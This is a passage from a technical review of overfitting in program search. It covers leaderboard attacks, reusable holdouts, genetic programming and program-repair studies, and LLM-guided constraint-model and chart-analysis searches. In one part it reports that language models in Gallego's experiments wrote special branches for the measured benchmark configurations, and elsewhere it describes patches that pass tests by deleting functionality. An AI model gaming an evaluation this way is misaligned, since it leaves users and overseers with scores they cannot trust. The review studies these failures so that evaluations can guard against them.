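*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar attack on machine-learning contests, where competitors submit lists of predicted labels. A competitor submits k random lists, keeps those that scored better than chance, and takes a majority vote on each label. The resulting list has an error below one half by an amount of order sqrt(k/n) on the n labels used to compute leaderboard scores, but it is no better than guessing on all other labels.

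*Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) describes an older attack that reconstructs most of a sample of n instances from about n² accurate numerical answers, provided the answers depend only on the sample. The attacker then asks a question whose average on the sample is far from its true average. The attack uses the interactive fingerprinting codes in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014), which give nearly optimal limits on how many adaptive questions an evaluator can answer accurately.

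### Parameters that are hard to guess

Gallego's attack works only if programs can tell groups of instances apart. A further theorem covers programs that do this by naming exact parameter values, such as a special branch for size 256. If no single value has a probability above p, and the programs name at most L values, the average inflation is at most

2hL × sqrt(p/N).

A program behaves the same way on all the values it doesn't name, so chance can raise its score only through how often the named values appear. On average, the count of each named value differs from its expectation by at most sqrt(Np). Adding up the L differences, multiplying by 2 to account for the contrast with unnamed values, and dividing by N gives the bound.

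Gallego's example is a cryptographic routine with two parameters, a modulus and a size. The modulus comes from a short list of standard values, such as 3329, 8380417 and 12289, so a program can have a separate branch for each. The size could come from about 100,000 roughly equally likely values. With 2,048 instances and 128 named sizes, the average inflation is at most 0.018h. If programs could recognise 128 equally likely groups, the attack would guarantee inflation of at least 0.031h, and in simulation it reached about 0.14h.

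The proof assumes the list of named values is fixed before the evaluator draws its instances. If the drawn values leaked, a program could name exactly those values and raise its measured score by h, however wide the range. Hard-to-guess values therefore protect the score only if prompts and feedback don't reveal them.

The theorem also doesn't cover programs that use ranges. A program can divide all possible sizes into 100 equally likely ranges without guessing any particular size. Gallego simulated an attack that used ranges and one that named single values, each with 25,600 equally likely values and 50 yes-or-no answers. The range attack inflated the score more than 40 times as much as the single-value attack.

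### The reusable holdout

An evaluator can also limit how much its answers reveal about the held-out set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a method for this called Thresholdout. It relies on differential privacy, which limits how much any single instance can change the probability of any answer. A search therefore can't learn enough from the answers to fit the particular instances in the set.

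The search can use the training set freely, but it can access the held-out set only through Thresholdout. For each candidate, Thresholdout compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores.

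With high probability, every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true value until the budget runs out. The number of held-out instances needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so scoring many more candidates takes few extra instances if few of the candidates overfit. In theory, the budget can grow almost as fast as the square of the number of held-out instances.

The theorem's constants are so large that it requires about 17 million held-out instances for 1,000 candidates, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. Dwork and colleagues say that the theorem's parameter values are not meant for direct use, and they used less cautious values in their own demonstration.

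In that demonstration, an analyst had 10,000 random attributes and tried to predict random labels, with 10,000 examples in each set. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and had the same sign, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on an ordinary held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout's estimate was valid to within its threshold of 0.04. When 20 attributes did predict the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

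For program search, the main difficulty is likely to be the budget. Each overfitted candidate uses up one unit, and when the budget runs out the search needs new held-out data. Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and limits the number of yes answers. A yes normally means that a candidate has failed validation. The guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. For 1,000 candidates and at most ten yes answers, this gives an accuracy of 0.1 with about 3,100 instances, but the search receives no corrected score for a candidate that fails.

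### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contest leaderboards, but it can also guard a program search against overfitting to the evaluation data. The evaluator stores the lowest error it has reported. If a new candidate's error is lower by more than a chosen step, η, the evaluator reports the new error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it reports the stored error again.

An error between 0 and 1 can fall by η only about 1/η times, so nearly all the answers are repeats. To describe the whole history, one needs only the positions of the improvements and their rounded values. For k candidates, this takes at most

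(1/η + 2) × log2(4k/η)

bits, which grows with the logarithm of k. Blum and Hardt then apply the union bound to the tree of possible histories, as Gallego does. With a suitable η, the error in the reported best score is of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) for n instances.

With 10,000 instances, their theorem puts the reported score within about 0.18 of the best candidate's true error after 1,000 candidates, and within about 0.22 after a million. Gallego's bound for one-bit feedback is 0.19 for 1,000 rounds, but it gives no guarantee for a million rounds.

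Because of the cube root, halving the error takes about eight times as many instances instead of the usual four. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a randomised version whose error shrinks as 1/n^0.4, so halving it takes a little under six times as many.

The Ladder also gives no score for a candidate that fails to set a record, and it doesn't report real improvements smaller than η. FunSearch chooses parents from a large database of programs with different scores, so it couldn't run on the Ladder's output alone. Running several Ladders in parallel requires more data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds, and the same reasoning should apply to islands that exchange programs.

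η is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that calculates the required margin from the candidates' errors on each instance. They describe its significance test as mainly heuristic. Under the majority-vote attack with 4,000 labels, this version's reported score stayed within the range expected from chance, while the bias of an ordinary leaderboard grew rapidly with the number of submissions. When they re-ran a real contest with 1,785 submissions using the Ladder, the rankings hardly changed. This suggests the Ladder did no harm there, but it doesn't show that the Ladder was needed, because the ordinary leaderboard had shown little overfitting in that contest.

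### What the limits predict about an ordinary search

When r is large, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a score is accurate, but the score may still be accurate. FunSearch's bin-packing search used 20 training problems, so a million samples would give an r of about 130B even at one bit each. The rule it returned still beat best fit on new problems.

One reason is that most searches aren't designed to extract information about the evaluator's sample. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) argues that the usual bounds are pessimistic because they allow for an adversary who makes the best use of every answer. It models an analyst whose knowledge changes according to fixed rules, and derives bounds that range from the fixed-candidate case to the worst case. Another reason, suggested by Blum and Hardt, is that people who use held-out data only to check whether a new model clearly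 beats their best one are in effect following the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues attribute the small gaps they see to successful strategies having short descriptions.

These explanations apply less well to a loop that accepts every measured gain, however small. In Gallego's construction, a program that does better on one group and worse on another raises the score only if the first group is larger in the sample. Such a loop keeps the program if it raises the score and rejects it otherwise, so the loop can fit the sample even if no one plans an attack. In Gallego's experiments, language models wrote special branches for the measured configurations although no prompt told them to game the benchmark.

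How much a score inflates therefore depends largely on the kinds of edits the proposer tends to write. If most edits improve a program on all instances, the accepted gains will mostly be real. If real improvements become rare while edits that help some instances and hurt others remain easy to find, more of the later gains will be false. The bounds contain no term for this mix of edits, so two searches with the same K and N can have very different generalization gaps.

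## Earlier experiments in genetic programming and program repair

In classic genetic programming, each program is a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and input values or constants at the leaves. The search picks parents by their training scores and replaces a random subtree of one parent with a random subtree from another. Less often, it replaces a subtree with a newly generated one.

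Over a long run, the trees grow with little gain in score, which researchers call bloat. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) lists five theories of its cause. One is that far more long trees than short ones compute the same function, so the population drifts towards long trees once improvements become rare. A larger tree also has more places where an edit can change the output on a few training cases without affecting the others. If the training answers contain noise, many of the late gains come from overfitting to it. However, bloat and overfitting are separate problems, and overfitting can occur without bloat.

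### A validation set to choose the winner

Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues, in *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure* (2006), tested two remedies on six public data sets with yes-or-no answers. Each run bred 1,000 trees for 100 generations. They compared four set-ups:

- **Baseline.** Training error guides the search and chooses the program returned.
- **Validation.** The search gets 67% of the training data. In each generation, the evaluator picks out the trees that offer the best trade-offs between training error and size, and scores only those on the remaining 33%. The search returns the tree with the lowest validation error.
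- **Size penalty.** Training error guides and chooses as in the baseline, but when two potential parents have the same error, the smaller one wins.
- **Both.** The search uses the validation set and the size penalty together.

The table gives the average test error in per cent over 100 runs. The last column is the validation error of the returned program when the search used both remedies.

| Data set | Baseline | Validation | Size penalty | Both | Validation error (both) |
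|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Contraceptive choice | 31.2 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 32.1 | 29.6 |
| German credit | 29.3 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 29.6 | 26.7 |
| Radar signals | 10.5 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 7.5 |
| Diabetes | 25.2 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 25.1 | 22.4 |
| Spam | 13.6 | 13.9 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

Neither remedy made the returned programs reliably more accurate. The largest change in average test error was an increase of 1.3 percentage points. There was overfitting to reduce, since the baseline's error on the German credit data was 22.7% in training and 29.3% in testing. The validation set probably improved the final choice but weakened the search, because it took away a third of the training data.

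The remedies did make the programs much smaller. On the breast cancer data, the average tree shrank from 83 nodes to 34 with validation, 22 with the size penalty, and 6.5 with both. Using both also cut computation by 45 to 85%, depending on the data set, and slightly reduced the spread of test errors on four of the six data sets.

The last column shows selection bias. The winner's validation error was lower than its test error on every data set, by up to 3.5 points. Gagné and colleagues suspected that they were still testing too many trees on the validation set in each generation, so some did well on it by chance. Kernel Autoresearch limits this bias by validating only its small frozen archive.

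Their size penalty was mild because it only broke ties. The older form, which Dabhi and Chaudhary trace to Koza, subtracts a constant times the program's size from its score. If the constant is too small, it has no effect, and if it is too large, the search produces tiny, inaccurate programs. A penalty also can't help a search that never finds the right rule, as with the genetic programming baseline that Singhal and colleagues ran.

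### Nine ways to use the same training data

In *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming*, Žegklitz and Pošík (2015) separated the choice of which candidates become parents from the choice of which program the search returns, two decisions that the baseline makes with the same data. They compared nine methods, which fall into five groups.

| Method | Data that guide the search | Data that choose the program |
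|---|---|---|
| Standard | All training data | All training data |
| Backwarding | One half | The other half |
| Validation Start | Both halves, in one score | The same score |
| Random subsets (three versions) | A subset that changes every generation | All training data |
| Random subsets with validation (three versions) | A changing subset of one half | The other half |

One version of the random-subset method used a single instance per generation, and another used a subset of random size. The third used a single instance in 60% of generations and all the available data in the rest. Žegklitz and Pošík ran each method 96 times on each of six data sets, with 200 generations per run, and kept 30% of the data for testing.

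The standard method was best or tied for best on all six. On an artificial task with one cluster of points inside another, its median test error was 0.055, compared with 0.094 for backwarding, 0.099 for subsets of random size and 0.319 for single instances. On a breast cancer data set, the corresponding errors were 0.076, 0.082, 0.193 and 0.310.

Choosing the program on validation data made little difference. Backwarding tied with the standard method on four data sets and did worse on two. Adding a validation set to the random-subset methods gave a significant improvement in one of 18 comparisons, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% significance level used.

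Validation Start is the closest of the nine to a score that combines training and held-out error. It takes a weighted sum of the error on one half of the data and the absolute difference between the errors on the two halves. The weights are random, sum to one and stay fixed for the run. Validation Start did significantly worse than the standard method on four data sets. It also did worse than backwarding on two data sets and better on none, although both methods split the data in the same way.

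The formula itself may be part of the problem, because the penalty for the difference is zero when a program is equally bad on both halves. Suppose the difference has a weight of 0.9. A program with errors of 0.30 and 0.30 then scores 0.03, and a much better one with errors of 0.05 and 0.10 scores 0.05, so the search selects the worse program. A plain sum of the two errors would rank them correctly. The result is therefore evidence against penalising the gap between training and held-out error, but weaker evidence about adding held-out error to the score.

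Žegklitz and Pošík were surprised by how well the standard method did, since earlier studies had found that single-instance subsets reduced overfitting. They concluded that the benefit depends on the data. A more specific explanation, based on their results, may be that there was very little overfitting to reduce. On five of the six data sets, the standard method's median training and test errors were close (0.054 and 0.055 on the cluster task), and the median program it returned had only 5 to 12 nodes. The sixth data set, on forest fires, showed a clear gap, but no method did significantly better on it than the standard one.

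### Random subsets in longer runs

Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, tested random subsets in a setting where overfitting was more likely. They evolved formulas for 2,000 generations on data sets of 100 to 240 instances, using 70% for training. In each generation, the search scored the population on 10% of the training cases, which could be as few as seven. The search returned the program with the lowest error on all the training cases, as in the random-subset methods of Žegklitz and Pošík. They did not use a validation set.

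Random subsets usually matched or improved the test error, even though the search made only a tenth as many measurements. They also reduced the generalization gap in most settings and slowed the growth of the trees. This is probably because a branch that fits the noise in a few cases helps a tree only in generations when the subset includes those cases. Fresh instances would protect against this overfitting better than random subsets do.

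The benefit of using subsets of the training data depended on the problem. Geiger and colleagues used an artificial problem in which five inputs determine the answer, and added up to 45 irrelevant ones. The search did better on the full training data when it had only the five relevant inputs, but better on subsets when it had 25 or 50 inputs in total. On real data, subsets made no notable difference on the two problems with five or six inputs and helped slightly on one with 15. On the largest problem, with 124 inputs, the clearest improvement came from subsets in which the search selected varied cases instead of drawing them at random.

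Together with the 2015 results, this suggests that random subsets help when the search has many generations, few training cases and many irrelevant inputs to exploit. In a short search for small formulas, they mostly remove useful information. The two experiments can't confirm this because they differ in many other ways, including the size of the subsets and how the programs were built.

### Lexicase selection

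Geiger and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing parents. Tournament selection draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest average error. Lexicase selection compares programs on one training case at a time instead of averaging their errors. As *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021) describes it, the search shuffles the training cases each time it needs a parent and keeps only the programs that do best on the first case. It then keeps the best of those on the second case, and so on until one program is left. If several remain after the last case, it picks one at random.

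For example, suppose one program has errors of 0, 9 and 9 on three cases, and another has an error of 3 on each. The second has the lower average error, so it wins every tournament between the two. Under lexicase selection, the first program wins whenever the first case is considered first, which happens a third of the time. The method preserves specialists, programs that solve a few cases unusually well and may contain a part worth passing on.

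When the errors are continuous numbers, one program nearly always does best on the first case by a tiny margin, so the later cases hardly matter. Epsilon-lexicase, the version for formulas, fixes this by also keeping programs that are close to the best on each case.

Geiger and colleagues ran epsilon-lexicase and tournament selection 30 times on each problem and measured the error on unseen cases. With the full training data, epsilon-lexicase was significantly better on two of the three families of artificial problems. Tournament selection also produced trees up to four times as large. With subsets of the data, the two methods had similar test errors, and tournament selection took about 40% less time.

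Lexicase selection may still have an advantage when the task is to write a program rather than fit a formula. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) cites studies from 2015 and 2020 in which lexicase beat tournament selection on two suites of programming problems. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge later evidence that lexicase still does better on such problems when both methods use subsets. They also cite two studies of programming problems in which subsets did little or nothing to reduce overfitting under lexicase selection.

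### Patches that pass the tests

Automated program repair uses the same kind of search to fix bugs. The system starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and looks for an edit that makes the program pass all of them. The best-known early system, GenProg, applied genetic programming to this task. It deleted statements or copied them from elsewhere in the program, and scored each candidate patch by a weighted count of the tests passed. Researchers usually judged its success on the same tests that had guided the search.

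In 2012, GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined these patches and those of two related systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every test input, and correct if the patch repaired the defect.

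| System | Defects reported fixed | Patches examined | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Defects correctly fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 414 | 110 | 5 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 120 | 44 | 4 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 3 |

GenProg's results did not hold up, for two reasons. The first was a faulty evaluator, which accepted 304 patches that gave wrong output on the tests they were supposed to pass. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program ended without reporting an error but did not check the image. For the language PHP, the evaluator ran the test script with the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore pass by breaking the script that was checking it, and only 29 of the 196 PHP patches were plausible.

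The second reason was overfitting. Of the 110 patches that did pass the tests, 105 were wrong. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so the search could pass the tests by removing the feature. In one case, the patches deleted a faulty check against oversized numbers, which brought back a known security hole that lets a remote attacker run code.

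Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only removes functionality, to see how well deletion alone would perform. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other systems. Passing these test suites was therefore very weak evidence that a patch had fixed the defect.

They then corrected the evaluator, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. The added tests rejected wrong patches but couldn't help GenProg generate correct ones. A later system, SPR, could generate correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could generate only three of those patches.

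The tests also gave the search little guidance. Most of the defects came with a single failing test, so the original program already had a nearly perfect score, and any program that scored higher would pass every test and be accepted as a repair. RSRepair, which searches at random, reportedly found patches in fewer trials than GenProg.

### Testing patches on held-out tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured overfitting directly by giving each program two independent sets of tests. The programs were faulty student solutions to six small programming exercises. The course instructor had written one set of six to nine tests for each exercise from its description. The researchers generated most of the other set with a tool that searches for inputs covering every branch of a correct solution.

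One experiment used an instructor's tests to guide repairs of 778 faulty programs. GenProg found a patch that passed the training tests for 466 of them, and TrpAutoRepair, later renamed RSRepair, did so for 444. When the systems could use all of the instructor's tests, the median patch from each passed 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the patches tended to break more held-out tests than they fixed.

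Patches passed more held-out tests when the search used more of the instructor's tests. They were much worse when the researchers swapped the two test sets and used the generated tests to guide the search. In one exercise, the program had to return the middle value of three numbers. GenProg produced a patch that returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first, unless an earlier condition applied. Only one of the six generated tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number happened to be the right answer. The patch passed all six generated tests but failed two of the instructor's seven, whereas the student's original program had failed only one.

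Smith and colleagues also tried two possible remedies. The first was to strip unnecessary edits from a successful patch, which GenProg normally does. Turning this off made no significant difference to the held-out results. As in the 2006 classification experiments, smaller programs were no more accurate. The second was to combine several patches for the same program and return their most common output. This did not help when the instructor's tests had guided the search, apparently because the patches made similar mistakes.

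The students also overfit to the instructor's tests. They could see how many of these tests they had passed but not the tests themselves, and their final programs failed many held-out tests. The difference between their results and those of the two repair systems was not statistically significant.

### Later work on repair

*Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) automatically generated more tests for 224 bugs in Java programs and found that the extra tests often changed the patch but rarely turned a wrong one into a right one. Part of the difficulty is that each test needs an expected output. Smith and colleagues suggested that the original program could sometimes supply it, but this can't work for inputs that trigger the bug.

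In 2018, Le, Thung and colleagues found that overfitting also occurs in systems that work out a patch from logical constraints instead of trying random edits. Such a patch can satisfy every constraint derived from the tests and still be wrong on other inputs, because the tests describe only part of what the program should do.

Qi and colleagues gave the Most Influential Paper talk at ISSTA, a software testing conference, in 2025 for their 2015 study. The study's counts describe systems that could only delete and rearrange existing statements. A language model can write new code, so it may easily propose correct patches that GenProg could not produce. Incomplete tests are still a weakness, as in the contest programs that Pelleriti and colleagues re-scored on private tests in 2026.

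## Experiments that change the selection score in language-model search

In the genetic programming experiments, using a validation set usually left less training data for the search, so the comparisons mixed the effect of validation with the effect of less training data. A cleaner test keeps the candidates the same and changes only the rule that picks the final program. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in 240 searches.

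### Making constraint models faster

A constraint model describes a problem by listing its unknowns and the rules they must satisfy. A general-purpose solver then looks for values that satisfy every rule. In the social golfer problem, for example, the solver has to put golfers into groups each week so that no two play together more than once. For each week, a modeller could use one number per golfer to identify the golfer's group, or a yes-or-no variable for every pairing of golfer and group. Both models can be correct, but one may take far longer to solve.

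Michailidis and colleagues took eight problems from CSPLib, a public library, and wrote a working baseline model for each. In every run, a language model (DeepSeek V4 Flash) made 100 attempts to rewrite the baseline to make the solver finish sooner. The evaluator ran each rewrite on eight training instances and inserted each answer into the baseline model to test whether it satisfied that model's rules. The selection score was the total solving time. A correct rewrite became the incumbent if it was faster than every earlier correct one.

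When the search ended, the evaluator used eight validation instances to time the baseline and every program that had been the incumbent. The run returned the one with the lowest total time, counting 600 seconds for any instance that reached the 300-second limit. Sixteen other instances served as the test set. To balance the sets, the researchers sorted the available instances into eight bins by how long the baseline took, then drew one training, one validation and two test instances from each bin.

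The experiment compared ten search strategies, each run three times on each problem. The strategies differed mainly in which earlier attempts the language model saw. The language model, the solver and its random seed, the instances and the budget of 100 attempts stayed the same.

### Training winners and validation winners

For each run, Michailidis and colleagues tested both the final training incumbent and the program chosen on validation instances. Both came from the same 100 attempts, so the search can't explain any difference in their test results. The LLM-PV experiments did not include this comparison.

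Choosing on validation instances raised the average test speedup of all ten strategies. Speedup is the baseline's total time divided by the new model's. The averages are geometric means, so a run four times as fast and a run four times as slow average to 1. The ten improvements are not independent, because every strategy used the same problems and the same eight validation instances per problem.

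Of the 240 runs, 144 returned a model that was faster than the baseline on the test instances, and 67 returned the baseline itself. The remaining 29 returned a rewrite that had beaten the baseline on the validation instances but did not beat it on the test instances. These were about 17% of the 173 returned rewrites that had beaten the baseline in validation. None of the returned models gave a wrong answer on a test instance, though six timed out on at least one.

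The results varied much more between problems than between strategies. The averages in this table combine the reported results of all ten strategies.

| Problem | Runs faster than baseline on test (of 30) | Average test speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Tail assignment (aircraft to flights) | 30 | 4.28 |
| Vessel loading | 29 | 4.07 |
| Car sequencing | 29 | 3.06 |
| Error-correcting codes | 24 | 1.48 |
| Balanced academic curriculum | 13 | 1.15 |
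| Social golfers | 9 | 0.97 |
| Covering arrays | 8 | 1.22 |
| Balanced incomplete block design | 2 | 1.00 |

On the social golfers problem, the returned models were slightly slower than the baseline on average, even though each had won on the validation instances. With only eight validation instances, chance can determine which of several similarly fast models wins, and the finite-class bound guarantees almost nothing.

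### Validation and the baseline fallback

In this comparison, the validation rule can return an earlier incumbent instead of the last one, or the baseline instead of any rewrite. The training rule can do neither, so some of the improvement comes from having a safe program to fall back on.

Falling back to the baseline could account for a large share of the gain. Suppose the baseline solves a whole test set in 60 seconds, and a rewrite times out on one instance. The timeout alone counts as 600 seconds, so the rewrite's speedup is below 0.1. Returning the baseline instead gives a speedup of exactly 1. Each strategy's average covers 24 runs, so avoiding one such failure raises it by at least 10%, and avoiding three raises it by at least a third. These increases don't require validation to distinguish a good rewrite from a better one.

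In some cases, falling back to the baseline doesn't require validation data either. The published algorithm makes the first correct rewrite the incumbent even if it is slower than the baseline in training. Comparing training times would be enough to reject a rewrite that was no faster than the baseline. On balanced incomplete block design, only 19 of 3,000 proposals solved all the training instances correctly. Most runs on this problem never had an incumbent, so they could only return the baseline.

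Covering arrays are a better example of what validation can add. The training instances were small, with a median total baseline time of 24 seconds. Many rewrites that were fast on them timed out on the larger validation instances, a problem that training times alone could not have revealed.

Two more selection rules would separate the effect of falling back to the baseline from the effect of choosing a better incumbent. One would return the training winner unless the baseline beat it on validation instances. The other would choose among the incumbents on validation instances but leave out the baseline. Michailidis and colleagues compared only using validation for both purposes with using it for neither, and averaged the results over all eight problems. The extra rules would be most informative on the first three problems in the table, where 88 of the 90 runs returned a rewrite that beat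 the baseline on the test. The fallback could have made little difference in those runs, so most of any gain from validation would have to come from choosing a better incumbent.

Validation can also remove incorrect programs. Michailidis and colleagues adapted StreamLLM, an older method that adds constraints to a model without rewriting the rest. An extra constraint can speed up the solver by excluding many possibilities, but it can also exclude every solution. Of 102 training incumbents from this method, seven wrongly returned "no solution" for a validation instance, and the validation step rejected them. Four of the 24 models selected by validation still timed out on a test instance, and the average test speedup was only 1.02.

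### What the language model sees

The ten strategies also test using the score earlier in the search, to choose which attempts go into the next prompt. The table shows seven of these strategies, all of which use validation to choose the returned model.

| Strategy | Earlier attempts in the prompt | Average test speedup | Median | Runs faster than baseline (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | None | 1.99 | 1.75 | 14 |
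| Last-1 | The latest one | 1.68 | 1.16 | 12 |
| Top-5 | The five fastest | 1.74 | 1.44 | 17 |
| Full history | All that fit | 1.55 | 1.04 | 14 |
| Evolution of Heuristics | One or two fast parents, without their times | 1.80 | 1.22 | 16 |
| Evolution of Heuristics with feedback | One or two fast parents, with their times | 2.04 | 1.35 | 15 |
| Profile-diverse retention | Up to five fast attempts with different strengths | 2.26 | 1.48 | 16 |

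Sampling sends the same prompt 100 times and uses scores only to choose among the results, yet it had the third-highest average and the highest median. It cost $0.17 per run, compared with $0.12 to $0.15 for the others, because the language model generated more text while repeatedly working from the same starting point. Sampling found its final incumbent after a median of 26 attempts. The other strategies kept improving until a median of between 48 and 78, but those later improvements in training did not reliably produce faster models on the test. The confidence intervals are wide (1.27 to 3.18 for sampling), so the experiment can't rule out a substantial benefit from feedback.

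Profile-diverse retention keeps the fastest attempt, then adds other fast attempts with a different pattern of times across the eight training instances. Like lexicase selection, it preserves programs whose strengths on particular instances would be hidden by a total. Top-5 is a close comparison because it also shows up to five correct attempts, but it selects them only by total time.

The average speedup with profile-diverse retention was 1.30 times as high as with Top-5. That figure depends on a single run, in which a covering-array model reached a test speedup of 250.7. If that run had matched the baseline, the ratio would be about 1.03. Profile-diverse retention did better in ten of the 24 matched pairs and worse in 11. The benefit of showing measured times in Evolution of Heuristics is smaller but looks more consistent. Showing them raised the average by a factor of 1.13, with better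 results in 14 pairs and worse results in five.

A covering array is a table of symbols in which, for any t rows, every possible combination of t symbols appears in some column. The 250.7-fold model, which passed every stage of selection, requires the first columns to list those combinations in counting order for every choice of t rows. Michailidis and colleagues describe this as a restriction on the solutions the model can return. The baseline accepted all the answers the model gave.

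The restriction seems to go further. In the published code, the ordering requirements contradict each other when t is at least 2 and the table has more than t rows. With two symbols and t = 2, the second row would have to begin with 0011 when paired with the first row, but with 0101 when paired with the third. The model could not then find a solution, even when one exists. It solved all the test instances, so they must have avoided the contradiction, most likely by having exactly t rows.

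If so, the speedup is real for those instances, but the program is not a general model of covering arrays. The prompt specified models that remain solvable on any possible instance. Validation could not expose the fault because the training, validation and test instances came from the same pool.

### Training accuracy for parents, validation accuracy for the saved program

The constraint-model searches used validation data only at the end. A search can also measure validation accuracy as it runs, provided the result doesn't affect which programs become parents. *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution* (Dubey, Rana and colleagues, 2026) describes a search designed this way.

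One experiment searched for short Python programs that would help existing vision-language models answer questions about charts, without changing the models. Each program wrote the prompt, limited the length of the answer and cleaned up the output. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was given up to six of the parent program's mistakes and proposed edits. The evaluator gave credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, so a correct number could score zero if the model put it in a sentence.

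The search kept up to ten programs, ranked by training accuracy, and drew parents from this pool. In each generation, it separately saved the program with the best accuracy on a validation set. After 25 generations, it returned the saved program. Across three vision-language models and four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 16.6% to 41.3%.

Dubey and colleagues say that separating the two roles prevents overfitting, but they did not test this. A test would need to compare, on new questions, the saved program with the program that scored highest in training in the same run. All 12 runs divided the roles the same way, so the gains show that the whole system improved on its starting programs but not whether validation contributed.

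The validation set was also very small in the one case described in detail, Qwen3-VL-2B on the ChartQA benchmark. It had 26 questions, compared with 102 for training. In a published log excerpt, the search saved a program with 61.5% validation accuracy (16 correct answers) whose parent had 57.7% (15 correct answers). The vision-language model gave the same output each time it ran a given program, so repeated runs would not have changed these scores. The uncertainty comes from which 26 questions were in the set.

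The final accuracies are measured on each benchmark's full set of descriptive questions, including those used for training and validation, rather than on a separate test set. In the detailed case, the best evolved programs answered 75 of 128 questions correctly, and a program tuned by hand answered 72. Since 128 is also the total number of training and validation questions, the three-question lead could easily come from reusing the same questions.

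The paper also reports two very different starting accuracies for its largest gain. In the main results, the starting program's accuracy on ChartQA with this model is 0.5%, which rises to 55.7%. In the detailed analysis of the same model and benchmark, the starting program's accuracy is 38.3% on 128 questions, or 49 correct answers. Even if every other answer were wrong, the full set would need nearly 10,000 questions to bring the accuracy down to 0.5%. If the second figure is right, the gain is probably closer to 20 percentage points than 55.

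### Fitting constants on one set and choosing programs on another

A candidate program often contains constants that need fitting. If the search scores a program before fitting them, it may reject a good formula because its initial constants were poor. If the search uses the same data for fitting and scoring, it unfairly favors formulas with many adjustable constants. *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) fitted the constants on one set of data and scored the program on another.

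The programs predict which neural network designs will be most accurate after training. Each program combines four measurements of an untrained network, all of which take little compute, into a single number. The evaluator measures how well these numbers rank the networks using Kendall's tau, which is the share of network pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.8 means that 90% of pairs are in the right order.

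For the NATS-Bench benchmark, Lai and colleagues sampled 1,000 networks with known accuracies and used 800 for training. For each program the language model wrote, a numerical optimiser tried up to 1,500 settings of the constants and kept the setting that best ranked the training networks. The evaluator then fixed the constants and measured tau on the other 200 networks. The search used this second score to choose which programs survived, became parents and were returned.

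Lai and colleagues call the 200 networks a validation set, but scores on these networks guide the search. They are therefore a second training set, and the best score on them is subject to adaptive reuse. Tuning the programs' constants on the other 800 networks still reduces this reuse considerably. With a population of 20 programs and 20 generations of offspring, the search evaluates 420 programs. It can test up to 630,000 settings of their constants on the 800 networks, but it uses only 420 scores from the 200.

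The gap in the recorded example was small. The best program reached a tau of 0.826 during a search on the CIFAR-10 image data, while the reported result on networks outside the sample was 0.809. Part of the difference could arise because the search and the final evaluation used accuracies from different data.

Longer searches did not reliably find better programs. Going from 20 generations to 50 changed the final tau from 0.809 to about 0.805 on CIFAR-10, from 0.791 to 0.794 on CIFAR-100, and from 0.775 to 0.751 on a reduced version of ImageNet. Within a run, the best selection score can't fall, because the search always keeps its best program. A lower score on new networks could mean that the search overfitted to the 200 networks used for selection, or it could be chance, since Lai and colleagues report one result for each setting. They chose 20 generations partly from these final results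 on the evaluation networks, so the headline figures may be slightly too high.

The ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, removed the numerical optimiser and had the language model write the constants along with the formula. The final tau on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.809 to 0.783. This is evidence that fitting the constants helps, but it doesn't show whether the programs should be compared on different data from the data used for fitting. A direct test of that data split would keep the optimiser and use all 1,000 networks for both steps. The split could help or hurt, because removing it would give each step more data.

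### Scoring the parts of an equation

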